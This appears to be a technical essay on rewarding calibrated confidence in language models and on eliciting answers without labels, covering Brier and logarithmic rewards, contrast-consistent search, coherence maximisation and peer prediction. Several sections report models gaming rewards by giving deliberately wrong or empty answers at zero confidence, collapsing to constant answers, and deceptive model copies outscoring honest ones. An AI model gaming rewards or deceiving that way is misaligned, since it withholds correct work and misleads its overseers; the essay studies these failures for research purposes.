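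This expected score reaches its maximum of 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1. Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia, and its best answer, Canberra, has a 70% chance of being right. Giving that answer with a confidence of 70% scores −0.21 on average, while answering "banana" with a confidence of 0 always scores 0. The expert who steered a company towards a project she expected to fail gained in the same way, because its outcome was easier to predict.

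In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model they had already trained to answer correctly, then trained it further on the Brier score alone. The model began giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its calibration was perfect even though its accuracy had fallen to 0%.

### Adding a reward for being right

Damani and colleagues prevent this by adding 1 to the reward for a right answer:

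$$R = c - (q-c)^2.$$

The best confidence to state is still $p$, since the bonus doesn't depend on $q$. The expected reward is now $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which always increases with $p$, so the answer more likely to be correct has the higher expected reward.

If a logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, the expected reward is $p - H(p)$, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability $p$. An answer that is certain to be wrong has an expected reward of 0, while one with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of $0.60 - 0.67 = -0.07$. An honest attempt does better than a certain mistake only if its chance of being right is above about 65%.

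| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Bonus + Brier | Bonus + doubled Brier | Bonus + logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The tangents that explain proper scores also explain the difference between these columns. The tangent to the curve of honest rewards at $p = q$ runs from the reward for a wrong answer to the reward for a right one, so its slope is the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one. The curve therefore never falls if the reward for a right answer is always at least as high as the reward for a wrong answer with the same confidence.

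When the reward is a bonus of 1 for a correct answer plus the Brier score, a model that states confidence $q$ gets $2q$ more if its answer is right than if it is wrong. This difference is never negative. With the logarithmic score instead of Brier, the difference is $1 + \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is negative for any confidence below 27%. For example, a model that states 10% gets −1.30 if its answer is right and −0.11 if it is wrong.

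A larger bonus shrinks this region, but no finite bonus removes it, because $\ln q$ falls without limit as $q$ approaches zero. With a bonus of 5, the gap is still negative for confidences below 0.7%. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 always offsets it. Damani and colleagues therefore require a bounded score.

Only the penalty for being right with low confidence has to be bounded. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a reward of $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the stated confidence. The penalty for a confident mistake has no limit, but the reward for a right answer is never lower than for a wrong one at the same confidence, because the difference is $-\ln(1-q)$.

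A developer may even include the bonus without meaning to. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trains models on $2qc - q^2$ and calls it the Brier scoring rule. Because $c$ is either 0 or 1, $c^2 = c$, so this equals $c - (q-c)^2$, the Brier score plus the bonus $c$. The two versions give identical incentives for a fixed answer, so textbooks can treat them as the same score. If the model also chooses the answer, the version with the bonus rewards accuracy, while the version without it gives a top score to an answer the model knows is wrong and reports with zero confidence.

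### What the combined reward achieves

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and its confidence.

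The table compares the results on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
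| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |

The Brier term greatly improved calibration on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward itself. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained only on correctness to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis.

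The case for the combined reward is weaker on mathematics. The reward reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy, but the separate classifier also reached 0.10. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, the classifier had a 78% chance of assigning higher confidence to the right one, compared with 67% for the combined reward. However, the classifier requires the developer to train and run a second large model.

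The sum-to-one constraint can also be used to test a trained model. If the model gives several different answers to the same question and at most one can be right, its confidences in them should add up to no more than one. Training never compared these confidences with each other, yet on HotpotQA their totals clustered around one. On less familiar datasets the totals often exceeded one, so the model was too confident overall in answers that contradicted each other.

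### When models learn to make mistakes

The logarithmic version in the table shows no sign of deliberate mistakes, but Damani and colleagues did find them in a toy task designed to keep the model uncertain. The model saw up to five draws from a random distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could instead give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. The model predicted correctly 34.4% of the time under the Brier version, but under the logarithmic version it gave an invalid answer almost every time, with an accuracy of 0 and a calibration error of 0.00.

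Tan and colleagues found the same behaviour on ordinary datasets with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. The table gives accuracy on some of their test questions. "Reduced HotpotQA" is their own version of HotpotQA with paragraphs missing.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Reduced HotpotQA, easy | Reduced HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
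| Bonus + Brier | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Bonus + doubled Brier | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Bonus + logarithmic | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Bonus + logarithmic ÷ 5.3 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 62.7% | 20.9% |
| Unbounded penalty for confident mistakes only | 31.7% | 29.2% | 61.1% | 19.2% |

On the reduced HotpotQA, accuracy fell proportionally more on hard questions, as the theory predicts. The doubled Brier term lowered accuracy less than the logarithmic term did, and its break-even point is lower, at 50%. Some trained models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

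The model was right only about a third of the time on hard BigMath questions, so by this calculation mistakes should have been rewarded there too, but accuracy barely fell. Tan and colleagues don't establish exactly when the problem appears. Damani and colleagues may also have missed some mistakes because they tested only on questions with both paragraphs present, where mistakes are rewarded least.

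The reward in the last row lost almost 13 points of accuracy on hard DeepMath questions, although Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under their safe rewards as largely similar to training on correctness alone. This drop needs more explanation. The theory identifies the responses that would earn the most reward, but training may still fail to find them.

The combined reward might also slow learning on hard questions. Under $p^2$, raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 11% adds only 0.002 to the reward, compared with 0.01 for a reward based on correctness alone. In the table, the Brier version is behind on all three sets of hard questions, though by at most about two points. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports a conflict between the adjustments that improve accuracy and those that improve calibration, and gives the reasoning and the stated confidence separate rewards.

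### Clipped logarithms and fixed answers

Clipping the confidence bounds the logarithmic score. If the program treats any confidence below $\epsilon$ as $\epsilon$, the largest advantage of a wrong answer over a right one is $\ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$. Tan and colleagues suggest a limit of 1/203, which makes this $\ln 202$, or about 5.3. Dividing the logarithmic term by this value limits the advantage to 1, the size of the bonus for a right answer. The fifth row of the table shows that accuracy was maintained with this smaller term.

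*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) clips at 0.001 and gives no bonus for correct answers. Clipping alone would not have been enough, because a model free to choose its answers would still get the highest reward by giving ones it was sure were wrong and stating low confidence in them. Training removes that freedom by treating the model's written answer as part of the question and rewarding only the confidence it states afterwards. With the answer already fixed, an ordinary proper score is sufficient.

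Training Llama-3-8B on trivia questions, with confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, reduced its calibration error from 0.346 to 0.023 and left its accuracy at 63.1%. On medical exam questions, which weren't in the training data, the error fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On commonsense questions the error didn't improve (0.282 before, 0.293 after), although the model became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

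Damani and colleagues tried a similar restriction with the Brier score. It preserved accuracy at 62.0%, but the calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 when they trained answers and confidence together. They suspect that a model already trained on correctness alone is a poor starting point. Fixing the answer is safer for a developer who is satisfied with a model's accuracy and only wants to add a stated confidence. A developer who still has to train the answers has more reason to use the combined reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps that reward and also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

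### Setting the threshold in the question

A user may prefer a model that declines to answer when it is unsure. Suppose she wants only answers that are at least 90% likely to be right, which sets a target of $t = 0.9$. For any target $t$, the developer can give a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. Answering then has a positive expected reward exactly when $p > t$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is right.

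This reward is closely related to the combined one. Multiplying its scores by $1-t$ gives $1-t$ for a right answer and $-t$ for a wrong one. Stating a confidence $q$ amounts to answering at every target below $q$. Integrating the scores over those targets gives $q - q^2/2$ for a right answer and $-q^2/2$ for a wrong one, which is half the combined reward of bonus plus Brier. Tan and colleagues prove that any non-negative weighting of the targets gives a reward under which a model never gains by making deliberate mistakes.

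An earlier attempt to train one model for all confidence targets failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the training algorithm. The algorithm compares several responses to the same question, subtracting their average reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose half the responses are wrong and half decline to answer. A wrong answer scores −1 at a target of 50% and −9 at a target of 90%, but after this normalisation both scores become −1, so the target has no effect.

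He and colleagues drop the division and gradually reduce the largest penalties during training. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their four-billion-parameter model declined rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model responds to the target, but its accuracy still falls well short of 90%.

### Training on nearly constant confidences

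Constant confidence can also come from the training examples. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) studied Gemma 3 4B, a small model that gave close to its maximum confidence on almost every question. He used supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate examples. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the target confidence by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

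In April 2026 he reported the result of a plan he had registered before evaluating the model. He kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. This removed nearly all the low confidence targets. The model learned to always state 95%, which was close to the best way to imitate the remaining examples. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 55% to 51%, where guessing would give 50%.

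Cacioli then put the other 893 questions back, and this chance rose to 77%. When he shuffled the same targets among the questions, it stayed at 50%, so the model trained on the unshuffled targets had learned more than a format. The repair was only partial. The model almost always stated 5% or 95% confidence, and these answers were right 22% and 77% of the time. Its accuracy on trivia also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. He tried this change only after seeing the first result, and in a single training run, so it needs repeating. The original failure should occur in other models too, because a model trained on examples that all have the same target confidence learns to state only that confidence.

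### Calibration and honesty

A model that gives answers it knows are wrong and states 0% confidence in them is perfectly calibrated and truthful about its confidence, but it withholds answers that it could have given. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scores models on four-choice questions with the Brier score, on the grounds that it rewards honest uncertainty. Higher scores are better, and random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% scores −0.1875 on average. A model that can rule out one option could choose that option, state 0% and get a perfect score of 0. Readers of such a score should therefore check the model's accuracy too.

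A calibrated model may also leave out information it has about individual questions, like the forecaster who always gives the base rate. A developer who sees only the stated confidences can't tell whether this has happened, because there is nothing to compare them with.

Before any training, a simple classifier that read Gemma's internal activity ranked a right answer above a wrong one 80% of the time, compared with 55% for Gemma's stated confidence. Stated confidence can therefore be a poor guide to the information a model contains. This gap is only weak evidence that the model is lying, since it may never have learned to use that information when stating a confidence.

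Good calibration on test questions is evidence that a model doesn't systematically overstate its confidence on questions of that kind. It is much weaker evidence about other kinds of questions, since calibration error rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on other datasets. It is weaker still when a stated confidence has consequences that the training reward didn't include, because a proper score makes honest reporting optimal only if the reporter has no other incentives.

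The reward also depends on the program's marking, which can be wrong. Damani and colleagues marked HotpotQA answers by exact text match, so "JFK" would be marked wrong if the key had "John F. Kennedy". The model then maximises its expected reward by stating the probability that its answer matches the key, which may be well below the probability that the answer is right. If the key contains a popular misconception, the model gets the highest reward by repeating it with high confidence, and it will look well calibrated on any test that uses the same key.

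## Eliciting answers from language models without labels

For the hardest questions, nobody can write an answer key, and human checkers may miss a model's mistakes or make the same ones. Several methods therefore try to get correct answers from a language model without labels. They use the model's internal activity, how well its answers fit together, or how well one model's answer predicts another's. Each method maximises a score, and most of these scores can be maximised by a trivial solution that the method has to rule out.

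### A statement and its negation

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, look for answers in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Their method, contrast-consistent search, has four steps:

1. Write each yes/no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", as in "Are cats mammals? Yes".
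2. Record the model's activations for both texts.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and separately subtract the average "No" activation from every "No" activation.
4. Train a probe, a small function that turns an activation into a probability that the text is true. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers, adds a constant $b$ and applies a sigmoid.

Let $p^+$ and $p^-$ be the probe's probabilities for the "Yes" text and the "No" text. With the sign of the published loss reversed, its score on one question is

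$$-(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 \;-\; \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term penalises violations of the sum-to-one constraint. Alone, it has a trivial maximiser, a probe that gives 0.5 to every text and so gets the maximum score of 0. The second term penalises that probe for its lack of confidence. But the second term alone also has a trivial maximiser, a probe that gives every text a probability of 0 and so calls both answers false.

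| Probabilities for "Yes" and "No" | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | −0.04 | −0.16 | −0.20 |
| 0 and 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 and 0 on every question | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 for the true answer, 0 for the false one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Together the two terms rule out both of these outputs, but they still allow a probe that answers "Yes" to every question by detecting the last word of each text. The separate subtraction in step 3 prevents a linear probe from doing this. It makes the activations average zero within both the "Yes" group and the "No" group, so the probe's weighted sum plus $b$ averages $b$ in each. Answering "Yes" every time would require a positive value for every "Yes" text and a negative one for every "No" text, and then the two averages could not be equal. The probe could still answer "Yes" to most questions.

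The score also doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "Yes". Burns and colleagues tried both assignments on the test questions and kept the more accurate one, which uses a small amount of label information. They describe a way to make this choice without labels in principle.

The probe averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after adjusting their outputs so that they gave each answer equally often, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model's direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result is consistent with the probe reading what a model has learned, regardless of what the model outputs.

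### Any yes/no feature gets a perfect score

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that every yes/no feature of the questions maximises Burns and colleagues' score, although Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to do so. For any rule $h$ that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as whether it has an even number of words, setting $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ gives two probabilities that add up to one, the smaller of which is zero. The score is therefore 0, the maximum.

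Their second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Given any probe and any rival rule, we can make a new probe that follows the rival rule by replacing both probabilities with one minus themselves on each question where the original probe and the rule disagree. If the old probabilities were 0.9 and 0.2, the new ones are 0.1 and 0.8, and both pairs miss a total of one by 0.1. The second term does change here, from −0.04 to −0.01, because the original formula gives better scores to low probabilities. This is also why 0.4 and 0.4 score better than 0.5 and 0.5 in the table. Farquhar and colleagues correct that bias, and the two probes then get the same score.

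The theorems show that such probes would score perfectly, but not that a linear probe on real activations can follow any given rule, or that training would find such a probe. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probe's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%. It had often learned to detect the added word instead, with 100% accuracy from a substantial number of the 50 random starting points. Human reporters who answer according to the number of words in a question use the same kind of cue.

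A real dataset wouldn't contain "Banana", so later experiments used a character called Alice. In one, each prompt stated Alice's opinion of the review, and the probe predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the text, so the result doesn't prove that it had found a representation of Alice's beliefs. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

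Another experiment did not state Alice's opinion. The examples in the prompt showed her labelling the topics of texts correctly, except for texts about companies, which she always labelled incorrectly because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes gave the answer Alice would have given, and those probes remained accurate on other topics.

The method's successes may not be due to the score. Principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the direction in which data vary most, does not use the sum-to-one constraint, but it made similar predictions to the probe when applied to the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations. Much of the success seems to come from writing each question both ways and subtracting the averages in the first three steps.

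The first theorem refutes the claim that consistency under negation picks out knowledge. It doesn't show that the method usually finds something else, and the method's 71.2% accuracy suggests that truth is often a prominent feature when no one has added a distraction. The harder disagreement is about future methods with more consistency conditions. Collin Burns has suggested that only a few features would satisfy these conditions, so a developer could list those features and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many features to satisfy them, because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text, and each of these sets of beliefs is roughly consistent. Their argument is stronger, since adding logical conditions doesn't help to separate one consistent set of beliefs from another.

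### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a pretrained model's predictions instead of its activations. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, labels a set of claims "True" or "False" and then trains the model on those labels. The main part of its score, mutual predictability, is

$$\sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other claims and their labels}),$$

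where $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ is its label and $P$ is the probability that the model gives. To compute it, a program shows the model all the other labelled claims as examples and asks for the label of the remaining one.

The forecaster is fixed and the search chooses the outcomes, so the search favours the labels that are easiest to predict. The usual argument that the logarithmic score encourages honest forecasts therefore doesn't apply to this objective, even though the two look alike.

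Labels are easiest to predict when they are all the same. Given "True" labels for 99 of 100 claims, the model might assign "True" a probability of 99% for the remaining claim, whatever that claim is. If it predicts every label this way, the total score is −1.0. If all the labels are correct and the model predicts each with a probability of 90%, the total is −10.5.

Wen and colleagues use logical rules to rule out giving every claim the same label. For example, when the claims compare two responses A and B, "A is better" and "B is better" must have opposite labels. The full score is mutual predictability times a weight $\alpha$, initially 50, minus the number of rule violations.

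The deduction alone may be too small. If the 100 claims form 50 opposing pairs, identical labels break the rule in every pair, and the formula counts each pair twice. With $\alpha = 50$, identical labels score $-50 - 100 = -150$ and correct ones score −527. The weight would have to be below about 10 for the correct labels to win. Wen and colleagues did find that maximising the score left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly:

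1. Give eight random claims random labels.
2. Pick another claim, favouring those with logical links to claims that already have labels, and give it the label the model finds likelier.
3. If two labels conflict, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, keep it only with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.
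5. Repeat from step 2. The search can return to claims it has already labelled.

For opposing comparisons, the repair forces half the labels to be "True" and half "False", which rules out the identical labels that the penalty was too weak to prevent. For factual and mathematical questions, the rule is only that two different answers can't both be true, so every answer can still be labelled "False". Only the model's own predictions can then prevent the labels from all becoming the same.

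The experiments fit this account. Without the logical rules, the search almost always gave every claim the same label on Alpaca, a set of comparisons between responses to users' requests. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the results there were only moderately worse than with the rules.

The table shows accuracy on test questions after training on labels from different sources. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and the last task is to say which of two blog posts a man wrote. For Alpaca, the first column uses labels from single human annotators, since no better ones were available for training.

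| Task | Correct or human labels | Internal coherence | Labels from GPT-4o | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | not reported |

People scored only about 60% on the last task, so the method can bring out an ability that a model would not have learned from human labels. Wen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, write that they were sceptical at first because the results looked too good. They reran the experiments with the labels deleted from the data file, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code and a different model.

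They also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored the same as an assistant trained with high-quality human labels. It scored higher for chat and safety and lower for mathematics and coding. However, another model assigned these scores, so they show only that this model rated the two assistants about equally overall.

The method finds only concepts that the model already treats as natural. In one test, Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun, and the method's labels were no more accurate than guessing. This test doesn't cover the problem that Alice's opinions created, where a prominent but wrong concept competes with the right one. Labels that follow Alice would also predict one another very well. Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to Farquhar's criticism, but higher accuracy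 on ordinary datasets doesn't show that it is one.

### Coherence as a short description

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

$$\sum_n \log_2 P(\text{answer } n \mid \text{answers } 1 \text{ to } n-1).$$

Each answer is now predicted only from the earlier ones, so the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. The negative of this sum is the number of bits needed to describe the set using the model as the code, so maximising coherence means choosing the answers with the shortest description.

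Mutual predictability instead predicts each answer from all the others, so answers can support each other circularly. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 99.9% to the answers to two questions both being "no", and 0.1% to both being "yes". Either answer then determines the other, so "yes, yes" and "no, no" both have a perfect mutual predictability of 0. Coherence also takes account of how plausible the answers are as a group, so it is about −10 bits for "yes, yes" and almost 0 for "no, no".

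It can still favour constant answers. A model that quickly learns to expect the same label again might need only 10 bits to describe 1,000 identical labels. If it predicts each of 1,000 correct labels with a probability of 90%, describing them takes 152 bits. The main theorems deal with this by assuming that someone has checked $N$ of the answers. They concern the answers that maximise

$$\text{accuracy on the checked answers} - \sqrt{\frac{2L + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

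where $L$ is the description length in bits and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With $\delta$ at 5%, the two sets of labels score as follows.

| Labels for 1,000 questions | Bits | 100 checked | 400 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, and right half the time | 10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| All correct | 152 | −0.24 | 0.38 |

The constant labels win with 100 checked answers and the correct ones win with 400. With none, the formula has nothing to say.

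Qiu, Ismail and colleagues prove that, among methods of this kind, the best worst-case guarantee comes from measuring description length with the model closest to the process that generates the true answers. In practice, they take this to be a pretrained language model. For methods that use no checked answers, they conjecture when the same result would hold. The theory helps explain how a model can improve without new labels, since the useful information was already in its pretraining. It does not prove that the most coherent answers are true. In their experiments, searching too aggressively for coherence led to collapse, which they prevented by searching less hard and stopping early.

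### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A simpler way to train without labels is to sample several answers to a question and reward those that match the majority. This can raise accuracy at first. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions correctly 60% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 56%. If training makes it always give its most common answer to each question, accuracy rises to 80%, and every sample earns the full reward.

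But a model that says "yes" to every question also earns the full majority-vote reward. Which of the two models results depends on the path training takes. If an answer is already common across many questions, training may make it more likely on all of them at once, because the same parameters produce every answer. The reward would keep rising or stay level while accuracy fell, so a developer who watched only the reward wouldn't notice the problem.

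Rewarding low entropy has the same weakness, since a model that is certain of the same answer to every question has zero entropy. Wen and colleagues note that several studies of this approach used Qwen models on mathematics and coding. They also mention evidence that Qwen models improve on some benchmarks even when the rewards are random, apparently because the test questions had leaked into their training data. A rise in a Qwen model's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it learned anything from a label-free reward.

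*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) shows the collapse happening in MedGemma-4B, a four-billion-parameter model that answers questions about medical images. On 158 questions, rephrasing changed the model's answer 14.6% of the time. For one chest image, it gave a confident "yes" to "Is there pleural effusion?" but leaned towards "no" on "Is pleural fluid present?", which means the same thing.

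They first trained the model only to give the same probabilities for both phrasings, using a symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence as the penalty. The model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, whatever the image showed. The gap between the probabilities for the two phrasings almost vanished, but accuracy fell to chance.

They then added the logarithmic score of the correct answer for both phrasings, which penalises a constant "Yes". With the combined score, the answer changed only 4.4% of the time, and accuracy was 82.3%, compared with 84.2% before training, a difference of three questions out of 158. On a second set of X-rays, changes fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. The fix works, but it needs correct answers, so it doesn't help where nobody has them.

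### Predicting another model's answer

A payer can give human reporters no credit for constant answers by paying for mutual information. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this idea to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, predicts one participant's answer, first without help and then after seeing another's. If $A_s$ is the answer it sees (the source) and $A_t$ is the one it predicts (the target), the source earns

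$$\ln \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \ln \Pr(A_t).$$

A constant answer doesn't change the expert's prediction, so the source earns 0, even if everyone gives the same answer. In the hidden-label example, two honest reporters agree 68% of the time. A source earns 0.31 when their answers match and −0.45 when they don't, so it earns 0.07 on average.

Using an expert that reads the question also removes one loophole. If the participants answered according to the number of words in the question, an expert that had learned this pattern could predict the target without the source, so following the cue would not raise their score. A cue that the expert can't recognise would still raise it, and such cues include a misconception that the participants share but a weaker expert has not learned.

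To compute the score, a program shows the expert three earlier questions with both participants' answers, followed by the new question and the source's answer. It then reads the probability the expert assigns to the target's exact text. A second prompt leaves out the source's answers. The expert doesn't have to decide who is right. But most responses were 300 to 1,000 words long, so the reasoning and its wording affect the score much more than the final answer does. A source could therefore score better by phrasing its answer like the target's.

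### Can honesty pay every agent most?

Qiu, Carroll and Allen state that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays any agent more, if all the models share the same prior beliefs. For the participants this follows from information monotonicity, since garbling an answer can't increase its mutual information with another. The experts have a separate payment, however:

$$\ln \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) + \ln \Pr(A_t).$$

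Both terms are proper scores, so an expert does best to report honestly, but it scores higher when the answers are easier to predict. If every participant always gives the same answer, the expert predicts it with certainty and scores 0, the highest score possible, compared with −1.32 for honest answers in the hidden-label example. This is also an equilibrium, because a participant who is the only one to change its answer still scores 0.

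The claim is therefore false for experts, and the published proof of it covers only participants. The payments for one source and one expert are:

| Payment | Everyone honest | Everyone constant |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.07 | 0 |
| Expert | −1.32 | 0 |
| Both together | −1.25 | 0 |
| Source, with the second term tripled | 1.45 | 0 |
| Both together, with the second term tripled | 0.13 | 0 |

The last two rows follow Schoenebeck and Yu's mechanism, as adapted by Qiu, Carroll and Allen. According to Qiu, Carroll and Allen's appendix, the original mechanism multiplies the second term of the source's payment by 3. The source and the expert together then earn twice the mutual information, so honesty maximises their total payment. Qiu, Carroll and Allen dropped the multiplier to make the scores more stable for evaluation, and acknowledge that this loses a guarantee about total payments. Even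 with the multiplier, an expert concerned only with its own payment would still prefer constant answers.

This did no harm in the experiments, because the experts were never trained on their rewards. It could matter if a developer rewarded one model for both roles, since the model could increase its reward as an expert by making its own answers predictable. Keeping the roles separate avoids the problem.

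A second theorem drops the assumption of shared beliefs but requires large, diverse groups of participants and experts. It requires about 1,500 of each for a question with four possible answers, moderate disagreement ($I_0 + L_0 = 2$ in the paper's notation), a possible gain from lying of up to 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure. The training experiment had four participants and one expert, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover its results.

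### How well it works

For the training experiment, Qiu, Carroll and Allen first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then collected answers from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, at least one of them instructed to deceive, and scored the answers with an expert of only 135 million parameters. Training the fine-tuned model on 120,000 pairs to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones recovered most of the lost accuracy. Asking a model to grade the answers directly worked less well, even when the grader had seven billion parameters.

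Qiu, Carroll and Allen also tested whether the scores could tell honest participants from deceptive ones. Direct grading did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of the grader. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap widened, even when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the size of the expert. They explain that a strong expert can answer without the source, so the source has little effect on it, while a weak expert relies on the source and is helped or misled much more. They found the same trend with participants from different model families, and with a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback.

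The same property makes the choice of expert important. The next table shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Such correlations are low partly because correctness is a yes/no variable.

| Parameters of the expert or grader | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
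| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. But when an expert of the same size scored participants with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the larger models generally scored higher. Qiu, Carroll and Allen sensibly suggest choosing the expert by testing candidates on a few tasks with known answers, though this means the method needs some labels.

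Results also vary by subject. Across domains within a subject, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction would therefore be a poor way to judge a model's general knowledge, where shared misconceptions are a particular worry.

Enough of the participants also have to be honest. With four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and a seven-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy earned less than the honest ones, but when two or more copies were deceptive, they earned more. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honesty still earned more when two copies were deceptive, and results were mixed with three. The deceptive copies shared an instruction to give convincing false answers but had no other plan to coordinate. Qiu, Carroll and Allen describe guarantees against deliberate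 collusion as an open problem.
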